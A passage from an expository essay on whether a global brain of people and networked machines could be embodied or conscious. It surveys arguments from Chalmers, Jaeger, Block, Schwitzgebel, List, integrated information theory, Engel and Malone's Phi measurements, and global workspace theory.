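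Chalmers's example of a thinker without senses comes from Robert Sawyer's novel *Wake*, in which a mind awakens on the World Wide Web. It learns about the outside world partly through the eye implant of a girl who had been blind, so even this fictional mind relies partly on a human body.

Chalmers answers people who say that thought without senses is impossible. Heylighen makes the more practical claim that intelligence won't develop very far without contact with the world, and a thought experiment can't settle that. Chalmers considers it very likely that a human born without any working senses would never learn to think. But he notes that GPT-4 did about equally well on many standard exams with and without the ability to process images. For systems that already have a library of human writing, an extra sense seems to help less than Heylighen's argument suggests.

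### Whether an algorithm can want anything

Jaeger's case is more radical and concerns life as well as the senses. He gives three reasons for his claim that algorithms are not agents and never will be.

The first is autopoiesis, or self-production, which Heylighen also uses to define life. A cell has to keep making its own parts or die, so its most basic goal is to survive. Nobody gave it that goal, whereas a program's goals come from the people who design and train it. A program also does nothing to maintain itself, since its owner can erase it and reload a stored copy without changing how it works.

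The second reason is that an organism has no division between hardware and software. Genes help to make enzymes, and enzymes copy and read the genes. Engineers, by contrast, design computers to run many different programs, so each program is largely independent of the machine. Jaeger concludes that putting a program in a robot doesn't give it a body in the relevant sense, because somebody else has to supply the robot and the rules that connect the two. If Jaeger is right, Chalmers cannot simply add embodiment to a program.

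His third reason is that organisms live in a "large world" and algorithms in a "small" one, where someone has already defined every problem, as in chess. An organism must first work out what its problem is. Even a bacterium can tell food from poison, and the difference matters to it because it can starve.

Jaeger's predictions about behaviour have not held up well. He wrote in 2023 that double meanings cannot exist in a purely formal system and that algorithms cannot deal with ambiguity. Language models now explain puns and often respond to a vague request by asking what the person means. Jaeger could call this mimicry, but if a system handles vague instructions as well as a good assistant does, calling it mimicry no longer identifies anything the system fails to do.

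Jaeger's point about goals is stronger. Evolution and upbringing give people many of their goals too, but people still have to eat, and they suffer if they don't. No current language model has to do anything to keep existing. Whether it can still be an agent depends on the definition. The robot that stands cylinders up satisfies List and Pettit's definition without wanting to survive. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence doesn't require wanting anything, and AlphaZero wins at chess without caring whether it loses. So Jaeger may be right about what programs lack and still be wrong to call artificial superintelligence an "unrealistic myth".

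His argument also applies less clearly to a global brain, because a network that includes people contains billions of living agents, each with their own goals, and so is not just an algorithm. But containing these agents doesn't give the network goals of its own.

### Cables, power stations and repair crews

The network is physical and includes cables on the seabed, data centres that need cooling, and the power stations that supply them. Heylighen has long counted buildings and cars as part of the superorganism's body. Whether this infrastructure answers the embodiment objection depends on how many of a body's functions it can perform.

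The internet can sense and act. Satellites measure sea temperature, cameras monitor roads, and computers open valves and steer ships. This gives the network far more contact with the world than any animal has, though no single part of it uses all that information together.

The internet maintains itself only with human help. Ships' anchors, fishing gear and other hazards damage undersea cables between 150 and 200 times a year. Routers usually redirect the traffic automatically, a little like a reflex, but people have to repair the cables. When a volcanic eruption cut Tonga's only international cable in January 2022, the country waited about five weeks for a repair ship and its crew. The internet repairs itself only if such crews count as part of its body. If it consists of machines alone, it is more like a house, which also falls apart without upkeep.

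It is hardest to see what the network needs for its own sake. Data centres keep spare generators because their owners would lose customers in a power cut. When American phone companies shut down their 3G networks in 2022, they were weighing their own costs and the service they could sell, and the only resistance came from people and businesses with old equipment. This differs from a body replacing worn-out cells to stay alive, because only people and organisations had a stake in the shutdown.

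The infrastructure therefore gives the network a body in the sense that the network can perceive and act through it. It doesn't give the network needs of its own, and the network can repair itself only if people are part of the system.

### A mind with billions of bodies

The embodiment objection is weakest when the global brain is taken to include everyone, because a superintelligence made of people and machines would have human bodies and, through them, plenty of contact with the world. Its human members see, touch, get hungry and get hurt, and they put what they learn into words that others can use.

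A narrower objection remains, that only the members of a global brain have something at stake, not the whole. When you burn your finger, your arm pulls back at once and the rest of you attends to the burn, but when a famine strikes one country, people elsewhere may not hear of it, and those who do can ignore it. Turchin wanted to connect nervous systems directly, which might make the members' fates depend more on one another.

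Present technology is a very long way from that. In a 2019 experiment called BrainNet, Linxing Jiang, Andrea Stocco, Rajesh Rao and colleagues linked the brains of three people at a time to play a game like *Tetris*. Two of them could see where a falling block had to fit, and electrodes on their scalps picked up whether they thought it should turn. If the answer was yes, a magnetic pulse made the third player, who couldn't see that part of the screen, perceive a flash of light. Five groups averaged 81 per cent correct. Each signal carried only a yes or no, and did so less reliably than speech would have.

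*Coalescing Minds* (2012), by Kaj Sotala and Harri Valpola, considers a much closer connection, in which two people's brains are joined artificially. Surgeons have treated some epilepsy patients by cutting the nerve fibres between the two halves of the brain, and Sotala and Valpola suggest that joining two brains might work like that operation in reverse. The connections could run through an "exocortex", an implant that becomes as much a part of the brain as its natural regions. The result could range from better communication to the two minds becoming one.

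The Canadian twins Krista and Tatiana Hogan show that linked brains need not merge. They were born in 2006 joined at the head, and a bridge of tissue connects the parts of their brains that relay signals from the senses. Their family and doctors report that each can perceive some of what the other sees, feels or tastes. As a small child, Tatiana disliked ketchup and tried to scrape it off her own tongue when Krista was eating it. Yet they have grown up as two people with different tastes. Much of this evidence comes from people who know them rather than from controlled tests, and an artificial link might have different effects. Still, their case gives reason to doubt that connecting brains would automatically turn humanity into one mind.

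In any case, merging would not produce a mind without a body. Two people who merged in this way would have one mind with two bodies.

### A mind that runs on machines alone

The objection is more serious for Goertzel's kind of Web mind, which would exist separately from people. Such a mind would have no hunger or childhood, and at present it would depend on people for most of its knowledge and all of its repairs.

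Evidence from language models suggests that this dependence doesn't prevent high performance. A mind running on machines could learn from what embodied people have written and add cameras or robots where text isn't enough. It would probably still have some gaps in its understanding of movement and sensation, but even with those gaps, it could greatly exceed people at science, business or war. Bostrom's definition requires superiority in virtually all domains of interest, so how much the gaps matter depends on how many of those domains involve physical skill.

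Its independence is more doubtful, because the machines would soon fail if everyone stopped making chips and repairing cables. A network of robots that built and repaired its own hardware would remove this weakness and meet one of Jaeger's conditions for embodiment. He sees no prospect of programs that can do this in pursuit of their own goals. On this reading, the embodiment objection is a good reason to doubt that today's machines are self-sufficient agents, but a weak reason to doubt that machines could become superintelligent.

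### Minds that leave their bodies behind

Uploading would copy a human mind, which had developed in a body, into a computer. In 1988, Moravec described a procedure in which a robot surgeon scans a brain layer by layer, simulates each layer and removes the original. Weiss explains in *Posthuman Pleasures* that Moravec thought the person would survive because a person is a pattern and a process, not the machinery that supports them. In the final stage, the mind would lose even the image of a body and become "truly bodiless". Hayles regards this as a clear case of treating information as if it could exist without matter.

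Engineers might be able to upload a mind without the "mental code" that Heylighen expected them to need, because copying the brain's structure in enough detail could reproduce a mind that nobody understood. The philosophers Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom suggested in 2008 that such copying might be possible within decades. Chalmers is a little sceptical of that timing but thinks researchers will more than likely be able to simulate individual brain cells and their connections very well by 2100.

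In October 2024 an international team published a wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 139,000 neurons. A human brain has some 600,000 times as many. A wiring diagram also leaves out much of what determines how each neuron responds, so even a complete map of a human brain would not be enough to simulate that brain on a computer.

An upload would probably still need something like a body. In the 1950s, researchers at McGill University paid students to lie in a small room with translucent goggles over their eyes and cuffs over their hands. Most gave up within two or three days. They found it hard to think clearly, and many had hallucinations. An uploaded brain that received no signals from eyes, skin or stomach would be worse off, since the students could still feel themselves breathing. Its makers would have to simulate a body for it or connect it to a robot. The mind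 would have left its original body, but it would not be the "truly bodiless" mind that Moravec imagined.

Uploaded people could remain as separate from one another as people are now. They would be additional members of the network, and would form a single mind only if they also merged in something like the way Sotala and Valpola describe. This matters more to the global-brain hypothesis than the separate dispute over whether the copy would be the same person as the original.

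## Whether a network of people could have experiences

The members of a global brain see, taste and worry, but that doesn't settle whether the network has experiences of its own. When fifty thousand football fans in a stadium are delighted, few people believe that the crowd itself also feels delight. If the network has experiences, there must be something it is like to be the network, in addition to what it is like to be each of its members.

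### What a record of information flow leaves out

The objection from phenomenal experience is that someone could believe a complete record of how information moves through the network and still deny, without contradicting themselves, that there is anything it is like to be the network. The record would include every message, response and correction of a mistake, but each entry would describe only what some part does.

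In 1974, the philosopher Thomas Nagel argued that any account of a mind in terms of its functions would also fit a robot that behaved like a person and experienced nothing. The same point applies to networks. *What is it like to be a group agent?* (List, 2018) builds on Nagel's argument to separate two things that people call consciousness, awareness and experience. A system has awareness if it can access a piece of information, act on it and report it. Experience is how things feel from the inside. In List's view, groups can literally have awareness. For example, the FBI can be aware of a fact in an investigation. He also describes his university as asleep during the vacation, when the offices close and the mail servers send automatic replies, until a scandal in the press wakes it up. Even if a network had a great deal of awareness, whether it had experiences would still be an open question.

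The objection doesn't show that the network feels nothing, because a complete record of the activity in your sister's brain would not show that she has experiences either. You believe she has them because she resembles you in behaviour, anatomy and ancestry. But proponents of the hypothesis still need some further reason to think the network feels something, and they can't appeal to a close resemblance, because a planet of people and servers isn't much like a person.

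Critics also use the objection to deny that the network is superintelligent. This assumes that intelligence requires experience, but Bostrom defines superintelligence by performance alone. If experience improves thinking, perhaps because pain teaches an animal what to avoid, then a network without experience should do worse at some tasks, and tests could show this. If experience makes no difference to performance, a network can be superintelligent without it. In either case, researchers could settle whether the network is superintelligent by testing its performance, without knowing whether it has experiences.

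Nagel's robot example is also in tension with the extra premise. Anyone who can conceive of a robot that does everything a person does but feels nothing can conceive of intelligent behaviour without experience. They could still hold that a law of nature links the two in our world, but they would need evidence for that law.

### What proponents say, and why Spencer disagreed

Teilhard expected humanity to form "a single vast grain of thought", in a passage Heylighen quotes. He relied on his law of complexity and consciousness to connect structure with experience, but he could check it only against creatures he already took to be conscious. The meditation Russell recommended may change what people experience, but it doesn't by itself give the network an experience. In 1989, the American futurist Jerome Glenn proposed that human consciousness and information technology would merge into a continuum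 he called "Conscious-Technology". This too could mean only that people would have richer experiences and better equipment.

In Goertzel's theory, a mind is a pattern, so "a virtual mind is just as good as a physical mind". If he is right, a web of computers could think, but it doesn't follow that it would feel anything. He compares the Web mind to the psychologist Carl Jung's collective unconscious, which would not need feelings.

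Heylighen has treated consciousness as a form of coordination. This makes the question much easier to study, since researchers can observe how well the parts of a society act together. But coordination belongs with what List calls awareness. Traffic lights coordinate thousands of drivers, yet nobody thinks a junction has experiences.

Spencer concluded from society's lack of an organ of feeling that society exists for the benefit of its members, not the other way around. His conclusion is appealing, but in arguing against a social mind he assumes that feeling must be concentrated in one part of the body. More than half of an octopus's neurons are in its arms, which is hardly a reason to think it feels nothing. Spencer's stronger point is that the members' feelings already account for everything that looks like feeling in a society, such as public grief, so there is no need to suppose that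 society has feelings of its own.

### Block's nation of radio operators

In 1978 the American philosopher Ned Block imagined the Chinese government persuading a billion people to function together as a mind for an hour. Each person has a two-way radio and a simple rule for which signal to send in response to each one received. Together they control an artificial body, and their signals follow the same pattern as the activity in a human brain. If someone steps on the body's foot, signals travel across China and the body shouts "ouch". No participant needs to know what the signals mean.

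Block thought it absurd that this nation would be in pain. If he was right, functionalism is false, because the nation has a state with the same causal role as pain but feels nothing.

The thought experiment has practical problems. A brain has about 60 neurons for every person in China, and if each participant took a second to do what a neuron does in a hundredth of a second, the nation would get through only 36 seconds of mental life in an hour. But functionalists don't usually think that speed or numbers matter in themselves, so they still have to answer the thought experiment.

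Their best reply is that Block looks for the pain from the wrong vantage point. In 1714 the philosopher Gottfried Leibniz imagined a thinking machine enlarged to the size of a mill, so that a visitor could walk around inside. The visitor would see parts pushing one another but nothing that looked like a perception. A visitor among the neurons of a conscious person's brain would not see a perception either. In a story that Heylighen quotes, Edgar Allan Poe suggested that we regard the Earth as lifeless matter, just as the microbes inside us must regard us.

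A functionalist who accepts this reply has to say that the Chinese government could create a being that suffers, and could end its existence an hour later by telling the participants to stop.

Even then, a functionalist doesn't have to believe that the internet feels anything, because Block's nation copies the organisation of a brain exactly and the internet doesn't. The case matters more if Block is right, because proponents could then improve the network's organisation until it matched a brain signal for signal and still have no reason to think that it had experiences.

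### What people will say about a corporation

Block relied on readers to share his reaction, so it matters how common that reaction is and what causes it. In 2008 the philosophers Joshua Knobe and Jesse Prinz reported several experiments on how people talk about groups. In one, they asked participants to rate ten sentences about an imaginary company, Acme Corporation, from 1 ("sounds weird") to 7 ("sounds natural"). Five sentences attributed states such as beliefs and intentions to the company, and five attributed feelings or other experiences to it.

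The sentences about experiences sounded much stranger. Knobe and Prinz concluded that ordinary people have a concept of phenomenal consciousness and refuse to apply it to groups because of what groups are made of. Sytsma and Machery, in *How to study Folk Intuitions about Phenomenal Consciousness*, offered a simpler explanation, that a company can't smile, cry or wince. They gave 51 students the original sentences and another 22 a list of sentences about behaviour, with these average ratings:

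| What the sentence attributes to Acme | Example | Knobe and Prinz | Sytsma and Machery |
|---|---|---|---|
| A belief, intention or similar state | "wants to change its corporate image" | 5.2 to 6.6 | 5.6 to 6.5 |
| A feeling or other experience | "is feeling excruciating pain" | 2.1 to 4.7 | 1.6 to 4.0 |
| Something companies do | "is building a new factory" | – | 6.2 to 6.7 |
| Something only individuals do | "is eating a burrito with hot sauce" | – | 1.2 to 2.0 |

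The two kinds of behaviour differ about as much as the two kinds of mental state do. People might therefore reject "is feeling excruciating pain" for much the same reason they reject the burrito example. This doesn't prove that they think only about behaviour, but it means we can't use the original experiment to distinguish the two explanations.

In another study by Knobe and Prinz, participants gave 5.3 to the sentence that Acme "is upset about the court's recent ruling" but only 1.9 to the sentence that it "is feeling upset". The word "feeling" may not explain the whole difference, because the first sentence also includes what the company is upset about, which makes it sound more like business news. A further study described a chair that a sorceress had given a mind. Participants rated the possibility that it could feel happy or sad at 5.6, against 1.8 for Acme. So an odd body doesn't stop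 people from attributing feelings, and Knobe and Prinz suspected that people object to minds made up of other minds. Sytsma and Machery replied that the chair thinks, asks for things and complains, as an individual would.

The reaction also varies between cultures. Bryce Huebner, Michael Bruno and Hagop Sarkissian found that people in Hong Kong distinguished less sharply between groups and individuals than Americans did. A reaction that depends on wording, behaviour and upbringing is poor evidence against functionalist theories of consciousness. It would be equally poor evidence for group experience if people had rated groups as capable of it. To find out whether people object to what a group is made of, researchers would have to describe a group and an individual that function and behave alike.

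### Schwitzgebel's squid, mammoths and Americans

A reader who wants to set such reactions aside needs an argument, and the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel has supplied one. Schwitzgebel (2015), in *If Materialism Is True, the United States Is Probably Conscious*, addresses materialists, who think that people have experiences because of how their matter is organised. He asks them to agree to five things:

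1. Rabbits have experiences.
2. Aliens who behaved much as we do would have them too, even if their bodies worked very differently.
3. Some of those aliens could have bodies in scattered pieces, or bodies full of smaller animals.
4. If clever beings of this kind can have experiences, so can beings of this kind that are only as bright as a rabbit.
5. The United States is a scattered being at least as capable as a rabbit, and it has the features that materialists usually associate with consciousness.

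Schwitzgebel supports the claim about scattered bodies with two imaginary species. The "supersquids" have nerves that carry light, and most of each animal's brain is spread among its thousand tentacles. They can detach their limbs and send them far across the sea to hunt, while light signals between the limbs keep the animal's thinking as unified as before. They write about their emotions and dreams, and one of them speaks English well enough to pass for a human. The "antheads" look like woolly mammoths, but instead of neurons they have ten million insects in their heads and humps. They think ten times more slowly than we do, hold political office and love Shakespeare, though no single insect knows who he was. Schwitzgebel thinks that denying experience to either species would be prejudice about body shape.

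He then compares the United States with a brain, which he estimates has about 10¹¹ neurons with 10³ connections each, or 10¹⁴ in total. The country has about 3 × 10⁸ people, each with about 10⁸ light-sensitive cells per eye. People spend most of their time looking at things that other people made or did. If even 1/300 of this stimulation counts as communication, the number of connections is 3 × 10⁸ × 10⁸ ÷ 300 = 10¹⁴, the same as in the brain.

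This is generous, since a cell in your eye that responds to a beige wall hardly connects you to the painter in the way one neuron connects to another. Schwitzgebel also estimates that if one American in 300 is watching online video at a million bits a second, the total is 10¹² bits a second. But if all 300 million Americans talked at once, at the 39 bits a second that Coupé and colleagues estimated for speech, they would produce little more than one per cent of that. Schwitzgebel grants that a huge download would not be conscious, and argues instead from what the country does with its information. Its army goes around mountains, its census counts its own parts, and its diplomats threaten other countries and report its opinions.

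### What it costs to refuse the conclusion

Chalmers suggested to Schwitzgebel, without endorsing the objection, that the abilities of the United States may come mainly from the abilities of individual Americans, and only to a small extent from the connections between them. If two little people in a mammoth's hump steered it by talking to each other, it would be natural to say that they are conscious and the mammoth isn't. Schwitzgebel replies that 300 million people exchange far more information than two. He adds that a rabbit's abilities may depend on subsystems in the same way, since part of its brain detects a snake and passes the result to the rest. This is only a partial answer, because a single American can notice a threat, think about it and run away, while no part of a rabbit's visual system can do all three.

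Schwitzgebel discusses other objections too:

- **Synchrony:** the philosopher Andy Clark argues that human consciousness needs fast, closely synchronised brain activity, which a country lacks. But if all consciousness needed this, an intelligent alien whose thoughts took hours to cross its planet-sized body would feel nothing, however much it told us about its feelings.
- **Borrowed meaning:** Fred Dretske objected that the country's representations depend on the minds of others, as a thermometer's reading does. Schwitzgebel replies that Americans are parts of the country, while the people who read a thermometer are outside it.
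- **Usefulness:** Daniel Dennett thought it would be misleading to call something so unlike a person conscious. Schwitzgebel answers that we can avoid assuming that the country's anger feels like ours. It can impose an embargo, but no blood rushes to its head.

A materialist can also reject the argument's premises. They could deny that anybody is conscious, but that is harder to believe than the conclusion. They could say that consciousness requires language, but that would exclude dogs and babies and might still count a country with official spokespeople as conscious. Or they could say that it requires neurons, but they would then have to explain why a supersquid that describes its dreams doesn't have any dreams. Schwitzgebel himself is unsure whether he has shown that the United States is conscious, challenged materialists to find a better theory, or given everyone a reason to distrust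 theories of this scope.

Schwitzgebel's argument is weaker for the planet than for the United States. The United States fights other nations, makes peace with them and answers their threats, and he relies on this rich behaviour in his reply to Dennett. He remarks in passing that humanity as a whole may not behave in so many ways. Humanity has no counterpart to negotiate with, and nobody speaks for it. Someone who accepted the whole argument might therefore conclude that about two hundred countries have minds but that humanity as a whole does not.

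### Whether a conscious being can have conscious parts

The principle that no conscious being has conscious parts would rule out all these cases at once. The philosopher Hilary Putnam, a founder of functionalism, adopted a version of it in 1965. He stipulated that nothing that feels pain can be divided into parts that can each feel pain. His only stated reason was to avoid saying that a swarm of bees might be a single being that feels pain.

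A better argument than Putnam's against group experience is that if the experiences of individual people explain everything a group does, then a further experience for the group explains nothing and we can leave it out. Brain surgery offers some support too. Surgeons sometimes treat severe epilepsy in children by removing or disconnecting one half of the upper brain, and the children remain conscious whichever half it is. Yet few people think that a person with two healthy halves has three minds, one for each half and one for the whole. Parts that could be conscious alone seem to stop being separate minds when they are closely connected.

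But people in a network remain separate minds, so we can't learn from the surgery whether a whole could have experiences while its parts keep theirs. The argument from economy is also weaker than it looks, because neurons may explain everything a person does, yet few philosophers conclude from this that people have no experiences.

Block raised the best-known difficulty for Putnam's principle. Suppose that tiny conscious creatures entered your brain and each did the work of one neuron, or part of one, so exactly that nothing else changed. You would go on talking, working and complaining of pain. By Putnam's principle, you would no longer feel anything, and neither you nor anyone else could notice.

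This is especially hard for a functionalist to accept, because two beings could then function identically but differ in experience merely because one of them has conscious parts.

A more careful version may have fewer drawbacks. Kammerer (2015), in *How a Materialist Can Deny That the United States is Probably Conscious*, rules out experience only in groups whose conscious members stand in a particular functional relation to the group as a whole. In *Is the United States Phenomenally Conscious?* (2016), Schwitzgebel replied that it isn't clear this excludes actual groups. He also objected that the proposal makes a group's experience depend on details inside its members' heads, and that it looks designed to produce the desired answer.

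### List's agents without experiences

List reaches Spencer's conclusion without ruling out conscious systems that have conscious parts. He assumes that groups can be agents and asks what would have to be true for them to have experiences as well. The answer depends on a "bridge principle", a rule that connects a system's functions with experience.

Several simple rules fail on familiar cases. If every agent has experiences, a thermostat may have some. If experience requires thoughts about one's own mental states, a well-organised committee could qualify, but dogs probably would not. A rule that requires a living brain gives the expected answer about committees but also excludes intelligent aliens without explaining why. List considers it more promising to link experience to how tightly a system integrates information, which researchers express as a quantity called Φ. He gives three reasons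 to think that groups integrate it only loosely:

- Large organisations consist of units that depend much more on their own members than on other units.
- A board of directors would keep working fairly well if some of its members started to act at random, because the others would respond sensibly.
- Most of a group's information processing takes place inside individual heads, and much less of it between them.

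The point about separate units applies strongly to the global network. When Egypt's government cut off almost all the country's internet access for several days in 2011, the rest of the network worked much as before.

These are informed guesses, since List doesn't calculate Φ for any group. His argument is still fairly robust, because it requires only that integration be necessary for experience, not sufficient. He allows that an organisation might have a tiny amount of experience, far less than a mouse, and that a science-fiction group might have more. *What it might be like to be a group agent* argues that he rejects group experience too quickly, because groups could in principle integrate information well enough to have it, though their experiences would probably be very different from those of their members.

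A functionalist can reject List's distinction and say, roughly as Dennett did, that once we have explained awareness, there is nothing left to explain. On this view, a well-organised group would be conscious in the only sense there is. But the functionalist must also hold that how a toothache feels, beyond what it makes you notice and do, is an illusion.

The answer also matters for ethics. List thinks a group without experiences deserves rights only where they serve individuals, so a company may need the right to sign contracts but isn't owed everything that people are. By the same reasoning, switching off a global brain that felt nothing would not wrong the network, though it could greatly harm the people who depend on it.

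## What theories of consciousness say about the internet

Scientists have proposed more detailed bridge principles than the ones List considers, mostly to explain why people are conscious when awake but not under anaesthesia. Nobody designed these theories for a planet-wide network, and they differ on what the internet and its users would need in order to have experiences as a whole.

### Two switches, cut and uncut

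Integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi proposed in 2004, starts from the features of experience and derives what a physical system must be like to be conscious. One feature is that experience is unified. You see a blue book, not a grey book plus some blue. So a conscious system should be unified too, and its integrated information, written Φ, measures how much is lost when the system is divided into parts.

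Suppose two switches, A and B, can each be on or off, and at every tick of a clock each takes the state the other had. All four combinations are equally likely at the start. If you know the current state of both switches, you know exactly what both will do next, which is 2 bits of information. If the wires between them are cut, and each switch receives a coin toss in place of the other's state, then each switch's current state provides 0 bits of information about its own next state. The pair's integrated information is therefore 2 − (0 + 0) = 2 bits.

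If each switch keeps its own state, knowing both still gives you 2 bits about what comes next. But each switch alone now gives 1 bit about its own next state, so the integrated information is 2 − (1 + 1) = 0, because neither switch affects the other. *Qualia*, an early paper on the theory, makes the same point about a digital camera, whose million light sensors record a great deal but don't affect one another.

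A larger system can be cut in many ways, and the calculation uses the cut that makes the least difference. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues, 2022) presents a more complicated version that covers causes as well as effects and allows cuts that block signals in only one direction. Cutting off a part that only sends signals, or only receives them, then makes no difference. So a network in which signals only move forward from layer to layer has no integrated information, however sophisticated its output. This version also separates a system's unity, written φ, from the total amount of structure inside it, written Φ, but popular accounts use Φ for both.

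### Only the highest Φ counts

Almost any two things that affect each other have some integrated information, so without a further rule there would be minds everywhere, many of them overlapping. Tononi therefore adds an exclusion rule, under which only the system with the most integrated information in any overlapping set is conscious. Albantakis and colleagues illustrate it with a simulated network of three units. One pair scores 0.17, all three together score 0.13, and one member of the pair scores 0.06 by itself. Because the pair scores highest, it has a minimal experience and excludes the trio from having one.

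Tononi and Koch (2015, *Consciousness*) apply the rule to two people talking. Each brain contains a system with a high Φ. The conversation joins them into a larger system whose Φ is above zero but much lower than either brain's, so each person is conscious but the larger system is not. Tononi and Koch reach the same conclusion about the United States and its citizens, which contradicts what Schwitzgebel thinks materialists should accept.

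The same reasoning applies to the internet and its users. Nobody can calculate Φ for a whole brain, let alone for the internet. But if groups integrate information as loosely as List thinks, each user is conscious and the system they form with the internet is not.

If technology improved until the network, including its users' brains, had a higher Φ than any single brain in it, then by the exclusion rule the network would become conscious and its users would stop being conscious. They might go on working and chatting without experiencing anything. The philosopher Philip Goff, quoted on cur.at, concludes that brains would become "mere cogs" in the larger mind. Christof Koch, the neuroscientist who has worked most closely with Tononi on the theory, accepts this. In organism.earth's *DMT and Integrated Information Theory* (2025), he imagines connecting his brain to his interviewer's until the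 pair's Φ exceeds that of either brain. A single mind that sees through four eyes would then replace both men's minds.

The change would be sudden. Tononi and Koch predict that if the fibres between the halves of a brain gradually became less effective, one mind would split into two at the moment the whole brain's Φ fell below that of its halves. By the same reasoning, one small improvement to the internet could end the consciousness of billions of people at once, by raising the whole network's Φ above that of their individual brains.

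So on this theory, a global brain that includes its users' brains can't be conscious while the users are. A mind made only of machines could exist alongside conscious users, because it would share no parts with their brains.

The exclusion rule is one of the theory's most disputed parts. Tononi and Koch defend it as economical, since without it the same element would count towards several minds at once. *Exclusion and Underdetermined Qualia* questions whether the rule follows from the observation it is based on, that every experience has definite borders. An experience could have such borders even if the mechanism that produces it also generates other integrated information. *IIT’s Scientific Counter-Revolution* objects that the rule makes consciousness depend on a system's surroundings. A system could lose its experience by becoming part of something larger, while an exact duplicate elsewhere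 kept its own. Without the rule, the internet and its users could both be conscious, but any two people in conversation could also be conscious as a pair.

### How Koch's view changed

Koch was once much more open to a conscious internet. In his 2012 book *Consciousness: Confessions of a Romantic Reductionist*, excerpted in The Marginalian's *How Consciousness Evolved and Why a Planetary “Übermind” Is Inevitable* (2012), he foresaw people and their computers joining in a "planetary Übermind". He estimated that the world's computers contained about 10¹⁸ transistors, a thousand times the number of synapses in a brain. In *Could the Internet Ever “Wake Up”?* (2012), he told Slate that it might already "feel like something" to be the internet, although no single computer felt anything. He said a large power failure might be something like pain.

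Against the argument that scale could make the internet conscious, Dennett told Slate that a network built for other purposes was very unlikely to be organised like a conscious brain. Science 2.0's *Consciousness and Internet* raised the question of why ecosystems would not be conscious too if complexity were enough.

Koch gave a better answer a year later, based on exclusion. In a 2013 interview with *Wired*, copied on downes.ca, he said that interacting people form no conscious Übermind, and neither do ecosystems, because their parts affect one another too little. He found it "difficult to say" whether the internet is conscious. In the part of the interview that Carvalho (2014) posted to a mailing list, Koch raised his estimate to 10¹⁹ transistors but added that the answer depended on how well integrated the internet was.

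By 2015 Koch and Tononi suspected that even a single digital computer would break up into many tiny systems, each with very low Φ, because each transistor connects directly to few others. This reverses Koch's 2012 picture, in which the whole might feel something even though its parts felt nothing. In the 2025 interview he says that digital machines, as engineers currently conceive them, "will never be conscious", however intelligent they become. That rules out consciousness in an internet made of today's computers, but not in one built from very different hardware. Nautilus' *What Counts as Consciousness* lists the conscious internet among his "distinctly speculative" ideas.

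### An attempt to measure the internet's Φ

In *Integrated information as a metric for group interaction*, Engel and Malone (2018) calculated a form of Φ for real groups. As in the example of the switches, their basic measure is how much information a group's present state gives about its next state, minus the information each part's present state gives about its own next state.

They first analysed 68 groups of four people who had worked together on various tasks. For groups in the same room, microphones recorded who was speaking in each fifth of a second. For groups that communicated online, each line of chat counted as one step. Groups with a higher Φ tended to have higher collective intelligence. The correlation was 0.37, which corresponds to about 14 per cent of the variation.

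The second study covered 999 Wikipedia articles. Engel and Malone treated each article's editors as a group and counted an editor as active at the moment of an edit. Groups whose articles earned one of the site's two highest quality ratings had a higher Φ in the 60 days before the rating than groups whose articles earned lower ratings.

For the internet, they used records of traffic through one main link in San Jose, California, taking one minute about every six months from 2008 to 2014. Between 200,000 and 1.6 million machines sent data in each minute, far too many for the calculation, so they repeatedly chose 100 machines and noted which were active in each tenth of a second. Φ rose over the six years with three of their four ways of choosing machines. It didn't rise when they chose machines purely at random, but they had expected that method to miss most interactions.

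At first, about two thirds of the internet calculations gave no value or an impossible one, so Engel and Malone dropped the least variable machines and recalculated. New recording equipment also lowered the values partway through, and they corrected for this statistically.

One reason not to treat Engel and Malone's result as evidence of a single mind is that they only observed activity. Albantakis and colleagues define integrated information by what happens when someone sets a system's parts to each possible state. Suppose a news service sends an alert to one computer and, a tenth of a second later, to another. The first computer's activity predicts the second's, so Engel and Malone's measure can rise even though neither computer affects the other.

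The other reason is that Engel and Malone separated every machine from every other instead of finding the least damaging cut. Finding it means trying every division into two parts. There are 8,191 divisions for 14 editors, but about 6 × 10²⁹ for 100 machines. *Integrated Information in Discrete Dynamical Systems* describes a system where the choice of cut matters, made of two pairs with no connection between them. If each pair works like the switches that copy each other, the system has 4 bits of information about its next state and each switch alone has none, so separating all four gives a score of 4. But a cut between the two pairs destroys no information, so the true score is 0. The rising trend could therefore come from separate clusters of busy machines.

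Engel and Malone don't claim that the internet is conscious. They mention the exclusion rule and the dispute over whether Φ measures consciousness, and say that some neuroscientists consider the kind of complexity they found "necessary (but not sufficient)" for consciousness. They went further in the abstract of their 2017 preprint, *Integrated Information as a Metric for Group Interaction*, where they asked when it might be useful to regard groups as having "a kind of consciousness", but they left this question out of the published abstract. Their results are better evidence about teamwork than about consciousness, since higher Φ was associated with better performance in both kinds of group whose performance they could measure.

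### Whether anything reaches the whole network

Global workspace theory, which the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed in 1988, treats consciousness as a way of sharing information. Specialised systems do most of the brain's work in parallel and without awareness. They compete for access to a workspace that can hold very little at once. Information that enters the workspace becomes available to all of them, so a person can remember it, talk about it and plan around it. The neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene and his colleagues found that a word flashed too briefly for people to notice still activates some visual areas. When people do see the word, activity suddenly spreads across much of the brain about a third of a second after it appears, which the researchers call ignition.

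The internet has many specialised parts, but it would also need a narrow channel that messages compete to enter, and the winning message would have to reach parts that can use it in many ways.

The internet's nearest technical equivalent to such a broadcast is the system networks use to share which addresses they can reach. On 4 October 2021, Facebook accidentally withdrew the routes to some of its own servers. Routers around the world passed on the change within minutes, and Facebook's services were unreachable for about six hours. This was close to a broadcast to the whole network. But the system carries only routing updates, vast numbers of them travel at once without competing for a single place, and a router can do little with them except change its list of routes.

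World news comes closer in some ways. When the World Health Organization called covid-19 a pandemic on 11 March 2020, schools, airlines, investors and laboratories all used the same information for different purposes. But news doesn't pass through one narrow channel. Each person can follow only a few of the millions of stories the network carries, and people in different countries see different ones. The network as a whole also can't send a problem to one specialised part and use the result to choose which part to use next, as a person does when working through a problem.

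On this theory, the internet therefore probably isn't conscious, but better organisation could make it so. Its users would stay conscious too, since workspace theory has no exclusion rule. A much smaller system, such as a program on one server, might become conscious first. In 2024 the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenic Kirk-Giannini argued that if the theory is correct, AI agents built on language models might easily be made conscious, if they weren't already.

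### Why some researchers think only living things can feel

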